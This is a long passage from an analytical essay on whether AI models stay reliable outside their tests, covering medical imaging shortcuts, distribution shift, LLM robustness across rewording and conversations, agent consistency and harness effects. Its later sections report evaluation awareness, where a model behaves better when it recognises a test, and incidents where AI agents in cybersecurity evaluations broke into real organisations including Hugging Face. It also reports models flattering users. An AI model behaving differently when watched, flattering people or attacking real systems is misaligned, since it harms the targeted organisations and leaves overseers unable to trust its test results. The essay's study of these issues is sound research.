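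The researchers' first dataset combined 408 X-rays of Covid-19 patients, gathered from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital. The models did very well on unseen images from the same dataset, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. The researchers then trained models on the Valencia images and tested them on the first dataset. Performance fell sharply again, even though all the Valencia images came from one region.

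Heat maps of the images suggested why. The models were responding to areas outside the lungs, including the small letters that mark a patient's left or right side. In one test, the researchers swapped these letters between the X-rays of an infected and an uninfected patient. The model's estimated odds of Covid-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

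DeGrave and colleagues also considered other explanations. Simpler models lost just as much performance. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients might have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only cases where a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

The most worrying result from DeGrave and colleagues was that external validation can itself miss a shortcut. Patients' positions differed between infected and uninfected images in a similar way in both datasets, so a model could use this shortcut in Spain too. Some of the performance that models retained there was therefore probably spurious as well, and DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of it came from real signs of Covid-19. They tested their own reconstructions rather than products in use, so the study shows that this way of collecting data can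 produce models that rely on shortcuts, but not how many patients received a wrong diagnosis.

Few developers would have noticed the problem. Only one of the 11 chest X-ray studies in *A Literature Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Covid-19 imaging studies, had tested its model on an independent dataset. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later introduced tools for finding shortcuts in data before anyone trains a model, and applied them to four collections of Covid-19 X-rays. In the collection that computer scientists had assembled, image sharpness and contrast differed between infected and uninfected patients. The three that medical professionals had curated showed neither difference, though they could still contain other shortcuts.

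### How large the losses are now

Recent comparisons often show much smaller performance losses. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* covers six studies from 2022 to 2025. The table lists three of them alongside the Epic models, including one that predicts unplanned hospital readmission.

| Model | AUC in the original tests | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, original version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 (average) |
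| Epic sepsis model, revised and adjusted locally | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Epic readmission model | 0.73 | 0.70 (average) |
| Covid-19 and influenza on chest CT | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Prostate cancer on MRI | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Multiple sclerosis on brain MRI | 0.95 | 0.93 |

These figures fit the review of 86 radiology algorithms, in which large drops in performance were uncommon. Training methods can make a big difference. The multiple sclerosis model in the table was trained partly on artificial images, and a version trained without them scored only 0.84 elsewhere.

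A model's AUC can also stay nearly the same while its errors change in a way that matters to patients. The chest CT model's AUC fell by only 0.01, but the share of ill patients it detected fell from 87.9% to 83.4%, so it would miss 166 of every 1,000 ill patients instead of 121. It also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that a different threshold might restore the earlier balance between the two kinds of error. The hospital would first have to notice the change, and it would need a measure other than the AUC to do so.

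### Measuring a loss properly

A model may score lower in a new place because its training data didn't cover the conditions there, or because the cases there are harder for any model. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem with ten datasets for measuring the effects of distribution shift. Each dataset specifies which places, times or groups are for training and which are for testing.

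One of the datasets contains microscope images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect cancer. Standard models trained on images from three of the hospitals were 93.2% accurate on new images from those hospitals but only 70.3% accurate on images from a different hospital. This comparison alone doesn't rule out that that hospital's images were harder to classify.

For some datasets, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on data that included the new setting. One task was to identify from satellite images how buildings and land are used. A model trained on older images was 32.3% accurate on later images from the region where it did worst. A model whose training data included later images reached 48.6%. The 16.3-point difference is a better estimate of how much accuracy the shift took away, because both models were tested on the same later images. The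 second model's low score shows that the task was hard even without the shift.

Westlea could use this method to find out how much of the X-ray model's 23-point loss on portable images is avoidable. Portable machines may produce worse images, and the patients may be too ill to hold still. If a model trained on portable images also got only 75% right, better training data would not solve the problem, and the hospital would still need a radiologist to read those images.

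### When a good score predicts a good score elsewhere

Even if every model loses accuracy in a new setting, a test in the old one can still help a buyer choose between them. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many image models' accuracy in their original settings with their accuracy in new ones. For several kinds of photographs, including satellite images and pictures of wild animals, the models that did better in the old setting also did better in the new one. When the researchers rescaled the percentages using a bell curve and plotted old accuracy against new, the points fell close to a straight line.

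Suppose three models on a line of this kind are 80%, 90% and 95% accurate in the old setting and 63%, 78% and 87% accurate in the new one. Their order is the same in both settings, and the best model loses the least accuracy. But if users need 90% accuracy, two of the models reach it in the old setting and none does in the new one. Accuracy in the old setting identifies the best model but doesn't show whether it is good enough for the new setting, which is what step 2 requires.

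The lymph node dataset from *WILDS* is one exception to the pattern. Models with nearly the same accuracy at the training hospitals differed widely in accuracy at the new one, which matches what D'Amour and colleagues found about models with equal test scores. This exception matters most to a hospital because it involves medical images and a change of hospital.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found real data on which models that were more accurate in the old setting tended to be less accurate in the new one. They argued that earlier researchers could have missed such cases because of how they selected their models. This pattern can happen when models learn shortcuts. If the letters on an X-ray correlate with the diagnosis only in the old setting, a model that relies more on this shortcut will score higher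 there and lower in the new setting. Buyers can therefore treat a high test score as a good sign when they have no reason to suspect a shortcut, but they can't use the score to check for one.

### What the cases mean for the three readings

None of this evidence shows that a model must handle every input to be trustworthy. Google's eye model could not handle many of the photographs that Thai nurses took, yet it detected more cases than the specialists did. Requiring a model to handle every image before trusting it would have ruled out a useful one.

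The evidence is less decisive between the other two readings than it first appears. The original sepsis model missed two thirds of the cases at Michigan, so it was untrustworthy there under both the local reading and the context-bound one. The same is true of a Covid-19 model that fails at the first new hospital to try it. Such cases show that a good score elsewhere is not enough, but the two readings disagree about whether a model that works well at a hospital today must also keep working there next year, and these cases don't show that such a model will stop working.

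The revised sepsis model gives the local reading some support, because each health system got a usable model by adjusting it to its own records. But "local" still included varied settings, since Emory's model had to work across six academic and community hospitals. The Thai study supports the context-bound reading more clearly. Dim rooms and slow internet were ordinary features of the clinics, and a visit beforehand would have revealed them.

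The failure rate is harder to establish because published results are not a random sample of deployments. Suppose 1,000 hospitals install a model and it fails at 100 of them. If researchers publish half of the failures and 5% of the successes, readers will see 50 failures and 45 successes, a failure rate of about 53% when the true rate is 10%. The selection in *WILDS* also favors failures, since Koh and colleagues looked for shifts that caused large drops in performance and left out some that did not.

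Selection can also make models look better than they are. Companies have more reason to publish good results than bad ones, and a hospital that never checks its model has no results to publish. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study notes that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them. The study's four sites are a small fraction of the 95 organisations using the revised model, and all four had staff able to adjust it and measure the results. A small hospital without a data team might do worse. Success stories can go unpublished too. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* mentions that some providers had reported success with the original model.

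Brant and colleagues avoided part of this problem by choosing patients at random from everyone the eye algorithm had screened in India. To estimate how often models fail when they move, researchers would also need to choose hospitals and clinics at random from a full list of the places that installed a product.

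## How language models and agents behave outside their tests

A *language model* is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to what people write. People use these models in too many settings to list in full. Within a minute, the same model might summarise a patient's notes, draft a wedding speech and correct a spreadsheet formula for different users.

### Why the context is harder to pin down

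Users of a language model rarely know which texts it was trained on, so they can't tell which of their requests differ from its training data. If test questions appeared in those texts, a good score may partly reflect memorization.

The text that a model receives, its *prompt*, may include instructions from the company running the service, earlier parts of the conversation and whole documents, as well as the user's message. An *agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a database, that let it take actions. Its *harness* is the software that passes text and tool results back and forth. Suppose Westlea, the invented hospital, tests an agent that books appointments. A manager then adds an instruction to keep replies short, and a software update renames the date field. The hospital is now using a slightly different system from the one it tested, even though the model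 is the same.

Nobody can predict everything that the public will ask, but developers can know what kinds of change users will bring. People phrase the same question differently, mention important details late, change their minds and ask for the same thing twice. Researchers have tested models on all of these changes. The context-bound reading requires a model to cope with changes like these, so the variety of users' requests need not favour the unrestricted reading.

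### Reworded questions

*The Wording Effect* (2026) reports tests of eight models on rephrased problems from three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Microsoft's Phi-4 had originally scored 93.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It solved 38.2% of the problems under every phrasing and 99.2% under at least one. The gap between these two measures averaged 74.7 percentage points across all 24 pairs of model and benchmark.

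The 38.2% score is less worrying for a user who asks each question once. Suppose a model has a 93.4% chance of solving a problem under any phrasing, and the chances are independent. Its chance of getting all 14 phrasings right is 0.934^14, or about 38%, even though no phrasing is harder than the others. The score falls as researchers try more phrasings. It matters most where everyone must get the same answer, such as in a benefits office that has to treat people in the same circumstances alike.

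Average losses are a better guide to what one user would notice. According to *Brittlebench* (2026), changes that preserve a question's meaning can lower average performance by up to about 21%. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, by roughly 2%. Such changes also reordered some rankings. But *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models kept largely the same order on paraphrased versions of six benchmarks, though their accuracy shifted. Both findings can be true if models with nearly equal scores swap places while the strongest and weakest remain far apart.

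Some of the apparent loss comes from how researchers mark answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They traced much of the sensitivity to templates back to rigid marking, which can reject a correct answer if its wording is unexpected. For instance, a program that looks for "12" might reject "a dozen". They concluded that modern models are more robust to changes of template than researchers had believed.

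The unrestricted reading would still rule out every model that fails under some harmless rewording, including Phi-4, one of the two strongest on GSM8K in *The Wording Effect*. But a school where a teacher checks the practice problems a model suggests could reasonably accept such failures.

### From one message to a conversation

Most benchmarks state the whole task in one message, but people often explain what they want a little at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measures the difference this makes by splitting test questions into pieces. One question asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long before he is ready, then adds one fact per message. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours.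 The right answer is five, because he gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, maths and summarising documents. When the information came in pieces, performance dropped by an average of 39%, equivalent to a fall from 90 to 55. Gemini 2.5 Pro's maths score, for example, fell from 90.2% to 64.3%. To test whether the rewording caused the drop, the researchers also put all the pieces into one message. Models then kept 95.1% of their original performance, so most of the loss came from spreading the task over several messages.

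When models received information in pieces over several messages, they became much less consistent and somewhat less able. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and compared the good runs (the 90th percentile) with the bad ones (the 10th). Scores in good runs fell by 16%, and the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to propose full solutions too early and then rely on their own wrong answers. Repeating the earlier information with every new message helped only a little. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the original instructions, 59.1 with the information in pieces and 65.3 with the repetition.

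Another language model played the user in these conversations. Laban and colleagues think real losses are probably larger, since their simulated user always supplied everything the model needed. But a real person might notice that the model had answered too soon and correct it, so real losses could also be smaller.

Real users also revise details and move on to related tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested newer models on conversations with these changes. They built each conversation backwards from an existing test question, so that the last message completed the original task. This let them check the answer in the usual way. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5. In the middle columns the user makes one kind of change twice, and in the last column the user makes each of the three kinds twice.

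| Task | Questions | One message | Details added late | Switch from a related task | All three kinds of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 200 | 99.0% | 96.0% | 87.5% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 100 | 80.0% | 76.0% | 65.0% | 71.0% |
| Searching for information | 100 | 65.0% | 46.0% | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Fixing software | 50 | 86.0% | 80.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |

On maths, switching tasks did far more harm than adding details, perhaps because the model had to keep some of the earlier information and ignore the rest. The smaller differences are less certain. The fall from 86% to 80% on software is only three of 50 problems, whereas the fall from 99.0% to 80.5% on maths is 37 problems.

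Several of the other software results depend on a limit in the test. GPT-5.1 scored 72% when it got the task in one message and zero when the user's wishes changed, because it easily used up the 100 tool calls allowed per message. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 76% in both cases, but Tack and colleagues had raised its limit to 200, so the results don't show that it is inherently steadier than GPT-5.1. A company choosing between the two would need to test them with the limits it plans to use.

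Reminders again recovered only part of the loss. On database queries that followed a switch of task, GPT-5.5 improved from 65% to 75% when the software restated everything the user currently wanted, still below the 80% it scored with a single message. Such reminders are also hard to provide in practice, because the software would have to know exactly what the user wanted.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why systems that look up documents before answering fail in conversation. The researchers used 750 questions that each require several facts. Some systems already lost much of their accuracy when the question was reworded as a series of clues. Others found the right evidence during the conversation but failed to combine it into a correct answer. These problems require different repairs, since a better search tool might help the first group but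 wouldn't help the second.

A model whose performance falls sharply can still be the better choice. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on medical conversations that began with real patients' questions and has another model score the replies out of 100. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-4o was steadier, but GPT-5 still gave better answers at both points. This comparison doesn't establish whether a score of 59 is good enough for medical advice.

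The scoring method can also exaggerate a drop in performance. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. But the judge couldn't see the results of the model's earlier tool use, so it may have treated correctly reused information as unsupported. The six-point gap is weak evidence of a fault in the model until someone repeats the test with a judge that can see those results.

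### When people use the chatbot

Simulated users leave out much of what people do. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each of them descriptions of everyday medical problems, as though the symptoms were their own. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or a trusted website.

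The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone identified the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

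Information went missing at two points in the transcripts. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms; 16 of 30 sampled conversations began with incomplete information. Many participants then left correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models offered 2.21 possible conditions on average, about a third of them correct, and participants had to pick out the correct ones without medical training. Participants also listed only 1.33 conditions on average, which gave them fewer chances to include a correct one.

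Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice, which rigid marking can't explain. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Neither exam questions nor simulated patients, the usual cheaper tests, would have predicted these results. For some of the medical problems, a model scored above 80% on related exam questions while people using it scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, who identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time but did well on different problems than people did.

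The experiment took place in autumn 2024, so all three models are now old, and the participants read about symptoms rather than having them. Newer models may ask better questions, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that, because these models already had enough medical knowledge to name a relevant condition. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that doctors do much of their work before a case description exists. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and a conversation with the patient matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A benchmark that supplies the relevant symptoms doesn't test whether a chatbot can get them from a worried person.

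Artificial tests can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. Researchers had reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examines that finding and reports that more natural messages raised accuracy by 6.4 points in one of its two studies. Forcing the models to choose a letter from A to D caused some of the failures. The second study didn't support the conclusion that natural conversation solves the problem, so developers can't assume that a model will do better in real use than its test score by a fixed amount.

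These medical results count against the local reading if "performs well" refers only to the model. GPT-4o performed well on its own in the same weeks, and on the same cases, in which people using it got poor results. Those people relied on the whole exchange, in which the chatbot failed to ask some questions.

### The same task, run again

A language model can give different answers to identical prompts, so an agent that completes a task today may fail at it tomorrow. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success each time and the runs are independent. Its chance of succeeding in all of eight runs is

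0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

or about 43%. To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need to succeed about 98.7% of the time.

Two agents with the same average success rate of 90% can behave very differently. Suppose one has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the other always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth. The second will succeed eight times in a row on 90% of tasks. Its users can also learn which tasks not to give it, but users of the first agent can't avoid failures by choosing tasks.

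Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how consistent an agent's results are when it repeats a task. If p is the agent's success rate on one task over repeated runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would score 0.64 if its runs matched that rate exactly, while an agent that always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest would score 1.

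The researchers ran 15 models five times on each task from two benchmarks. The newest models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used the 26 tasks that earlier checks had found to be free of errors. All the models had low consistency. Agents often failed at tasks they had shown they could solve, even when the setting that controls randomness was at zero for the models that allowed it.

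An agent's inconsistency matters more when its failures do more harm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic, and recommends checking how an agent carries out the whole task instead of only the result. An agent might book the right flight but delete another passenger's booking along the way, and a test that checked only for the flight would count this as a success.

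So even the local reading requires an agent to succeed in more than one run. If Westlea's booking agent handles every request correctly on Monday morning, the hospital has learned little about how it would handle the same requests that afternoon.

### One model, two harnesses

The software around a model, called a harness, can change its score more than a new version of the model does. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the aim. It also measures how many actions the player needs.

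The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations to fit the context window. The best scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap between the harnesses is just as clear when the settings match.

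| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Whether Astra is robust to changes in its reasoning setting also depends on the harness. Its score varies by only 3.2 points across the settings with the Provider Adapter, but by 45.2 points with the Standard harness.

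OpenAI had reported a similar effect for its earlier models in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The settings retained the model's reasoning and compressed its conversations. When Astra came out, some press coverage compared its 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had itself made the comparison without mentioning this. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

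The Standard harness score is more useful for comparing models from several companies, while the other score is more useful to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's own features. Both scores cover a limited range of situations, since ARC Prize says its games have fixed rules and clear goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. On the context-bound reading, a trustworthy report of a score has to name the harness, and customers can't assume the score will hold if they replace the harness.

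### Conduct and the detection of tests

People also rely on a model to behave acceptably, for example by being honest or refusing to help with a crime, and its behavior can change with the setting just as its accuracy can. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checks models for undesirable habits such as flattery. In its test of longer conversations, 16 models each replied at every turn of real conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies. Grok 4.7 did best, failing 20.1% of the checks, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 24.0%. Grok 4.7 failed at least one check in 39% of conversations, compared with 32% of opening messages, though a conversation gives a model more chances to fail.

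The ranking of models on opening messages largely carried over to the conversations. But Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth to eleventh and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to fourteenth, mainly because they flattered people and spoke as if they were human far more often. A company that chose either model for its good opening replies would have found that it behaved worse in conversations than those replies suggested. Their successor, Claude Opus 5.5, however, ranked fourth and fifth on the two tests.

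Conduct is also hard to test because some models can distinguish a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation awareness* means that a model's reasoning or replies change in response to signs of a test, which doesn't require consciousness. Test prompts often have a recognisable style, such as a tidy multiple-choice format or an implausibly convenient opportunity to misbehave, and a model can learn to respond differently to that style.

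If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test is a different context from the one it represents. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests when it classifies a prompt as a test and 90% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of test prompts, it will score (0.8 × 99) + (0.2 × 90) = 97.2%. If it mistakes 5% of real prompts for tests, it will refuse (0.05 × 99) + (0.95 × 90) ≈ 90.5% of dangerous requests in use. Adding more test prompts of the same kind would make the 97.2% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 90.5%.

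Researchers have found that many models can tell tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines six models whose internal workings are open to inspection. In every model, a simple statistical tool could use internal signals to separate test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7, which is better than guessing but well short of perfect. Finding such a signal doesn't show that the model uses it when choosing what to write.

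The evidence that models act on the difference between tests and deployment is more mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews earlier work and distinguishes recognising a test from behaving differently because of it. One study it cites compared how often 25 models complied with requests in different apparent settings and found a gap of more than 1% in only five of them. Another found that models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested. Models also seem more sensitive to tests of safety than to tests of ability, which is a concern because a misleading safety score can do more harm than a misleading ability score.

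*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. A developer could make test prompts look more like real ones, or compare a model's behaviour in tests with a sample of its behaviour in use. If the model behaves similarly in both, people have some reason to apply the test result to ordinary use. A perfect score on a test that the model easily recognises would not give them that reason.

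### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, AI companies disclosed cases in which testers were wrong about the context a model was running in. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that two Claude models and an internal Anthropic model had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. The incidents went back to April.

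In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

A test of hacking ability is meant to reward successful break-ins, on the assumption that they can't harm anything outside the test. When that assumption fails, an action that would have earned a high score harms a real company. Being better at the task makes the harm worse, much as a more robust recommender could spread more conspiracy theories. An agent that attacked only what it classified as practice targets would be safe only as long as it classified them correctly.

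Keeping agents inside a test is mainly a job for the surrounding system, such as its network controls and the staff who monitor it. But after several disclosed incidents, developers can foresee that a test of hacking ability may be connected to the outside world by mistake, so the context-bound reading requires the model to respond safely when that happens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the model, says that the company built a new evaluation based on the Hugging Face incident. This adds one known danger to the range of changes, but the next misconfigured test may go wrong in another way.

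### Where greater skill has brought steadiness

Larger and more broadly trained models have closed some of the gaps seen in earlier ones. *RoParQ* (2025) finds that models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, typically answer paraphrased questions more consistently. Extra training on paraphrases made smaller models as consistent as much larger ones. Similarly, when Laban and colleagues put all the pieces of a task into one message, three of the smaller or weaker models kept only 86% to 92% of their performance, while several of the strongest lost almost nothing.

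On at least some tasks, newer models lose less accuracy when the user gives them information in stages. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on school maths when the user supplied the facts gradually. A year later, GPT-5.1 fell from 98.0% to 97.0% when the user added details late, and GPT-5.5 fell from 99.0% to 96.0%. The later conversations were shorter, which may explain part of the difference, but GPT-4o had done badly in 2025 even when the information came in just two pieces. GPT-5.5 still lost 19 points on searching for information.

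Newer models from different companies can differ in how reliable they remain as a conversation changes. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests personal assistants that must use evidence from earlier in a conversation. GPT-5 stayed correctly grounded in the evidence through all three states of the conversation in 76 of 100 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, got worse as the conversation changed and increasingly mixed up the sources of its information.

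For agents, the most detailed evidence on progress comes from Rabanser and colleagues, whose 15 models came out between early 2024 and mid-2026. Overall reliability improved only slightly over those two years, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on GAIA. The overall figure combines several properties that developed differently:

- Most models coped well with tool failures and with changes such as renamed fields or reordered data.
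- Newer models generally did somewhat better with reworded instructions, but many still lost accuracy.
- Confidence became more accurate, so that newer models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate.
- Newer models broke rules less often, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.
- Consistency between runs improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

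The last result may be because a larger model can find more ways to solve a task and doesn't choose the same one each time. Even perfectly calibrated confidence estimates may not help anyone find a model's failures. For example, a model that succeeds on 80% of tasks is perfectly calibrated if it reports 80% confidence on every task. On GAIA, models' ability to separate their successes from their failures didn't noticeably improve, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

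The good results on renamed fields are consistent with the large effect of the harness on ARC-AGI-3. A renamed field still contains the same information, whereas the Standard harness discards the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. A model can be robust to changes of format and still depend heavily on which information the software preserves.

These measurements come from only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and the newest models might do better. Still, they show that a buyer can't infer consistency from a higher average score. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring more reliability when an agent acts alone than when a person reviews its work. If Westlea's agent handles 200 bookings a day and gets 90% right, a clerk who checks each one before confirming it would need to correct about 20. Without the clerk, about 20 patients a day could turn up at the wrong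 time.

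## Whether a good record is enough for trust

Westlea bought its X-ray model because it had a good record: it was correct on 94% of 2,000 X-rays from another hospital. According to step 2 of the argument, that record didn't warrant relying on the model, because the model performed too poorly at Westlea. But people trust digital thermometers mainly because the devices have usually been right, and few could explain how one works. Philosophers have asked whether a record can justify trust in an AI model in the same way. They disagree about which cases, past or merely possible, the model has to get right.

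### Trusting a process that usually works

Computers run through far more steps than any person could check. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, call such a process *epistemically opaque* and ask how researchers can be justified in believing the results of a computer simulation that is opaque in this way. Researchers could never be justified in believing those results if they had to check every step first.

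Durán and Formanek's answer adapts *process reliabilism*, a theory from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain how the process works. Goldman compares such a process to a coffee machine. A reliable machine that makes a good espresso today will probably make another tomorrow, but a bad machine that made a good one by luck probably won't. Their version, *computational reliabilism*, holds that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

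Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek want researchers to have reasons for thinking so, and they list four sources of such reasons:

- *Verification and validation*: verification checks that the program carries out its mathematics correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- *Robustness analysis*: researchers build several different models of the same thing and check whether they all give the same result.
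- *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations*: researchers reuse methods that have worked before and avoid ones that have failed.
- *Expert knowledge*: specialists judge whether the program and its results make sense.

They consider expert knowledge weak on its own, and verification and validation stronger, but offer no way to measure how much each source adds. Each source must itself be reliable, and they admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

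"Robustness analysis" checks whether different models give the same result, which isn't what engineers mean by robustness. In one case, researchers compared two epidemic simulations that they had built differently but started from the same conditions. Agreement suggests that a result isn't a quirk of one model, but it doesn't show how either model would perform if conditions changed. For example, three X-ray models trained on Eastmoor's archive could agree about every portable image and all be wrong.

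Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the theory to medical AI. In their example, a system calculates chemotherapy doses, and doctors are justified in believing that a dose is right if the system usually gets doses right, even if nobody can explain how it arrived at this one. Durán and Jongsma doubt that software for explaining a model could replace this justification, because people would then need a reason to trust the explanation. But they accept that such software can add to the evidence that a system is reliable.

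Computational reliabilism doesn't support Westlea's purchase. Vandenburgh explains that justification on this view depends on how reliable a model is where people use it, which is often less than its accuracy on a carefully prepared test set. Durán and Formanek's description of validation is very close to step 2, since it includes estimating accuracy under the conditions of intended use and checking that this accuracy is high enough.

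The theory also allows a system to be reliable in one hospital and unreliable in another. Durán's *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* gives the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched those of local doctors. Some mismatches may not have been errors, since doctors in different countries can have good reasons to treat the same cancer differently. Still, a hospital in Copenhagen couldn't have relied on the American record to predict how useful the system would be there.

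Durán also denies that high accuracy is enough. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. Durán argues that this score does not justify believing that a person is a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to any accepted theory of crime. He therefore adds other grounds for reliability, including fit with established science and open debate among researchers.

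A record also reveals that a model is unreliable only after mistakes accumulate. Durán writes that his theory will flag a system as unreliable if its failures persist. A hospital that waited for this would discover the model's problem with its portable machines only after the model had missed pneumonia in some patients.

### From reliability to knowledge

Vandenburgh argues that even a reliable model can be untrustworthy in the place where people use it. His argument can be set out in six steps:

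1. To trust an output is to treat it as sufficient for belief, with no further inquiry.
2. It is appropriate to believe something only if one knows it.
3. So an output deserves trust only if its user is in a position to know that it is correct.
4. A person knows something only if the belief is *safe*, meaning that there is no nearby situation in which the person holds the same belief and it is false.
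5. People who simply believe a model hold the same belief whenever it gives the same output.
6. So an output deserves trust only if the model would also be right in nearby situations in which it gave that output.

A situation is nearby if things could easily have turned out that way, so the safety condition in step 4 concerns possible errors as well as actual ones. The condition also helps explain why a model should be right for the right reasons. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses Covid-19, but partly because of the space above the patient's shoulders. A healthy patient could easily have stood in the same position and received the same diagnosis, so the correct diagnosis is unsafe.

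Safety doesn't require a model to ignore irrelevant features completely. Vandenburgh imagines a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and reports "1" if z is above 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0. When x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3. The model is therefore always right, although y affects its calculation. By the same reasoning, a heat map that highlights an area outside the lungs gives a hospital a reason to investigate, but doesn't prove that the diagnosis is unsafe.

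### Clocks, buses, barns and SARS

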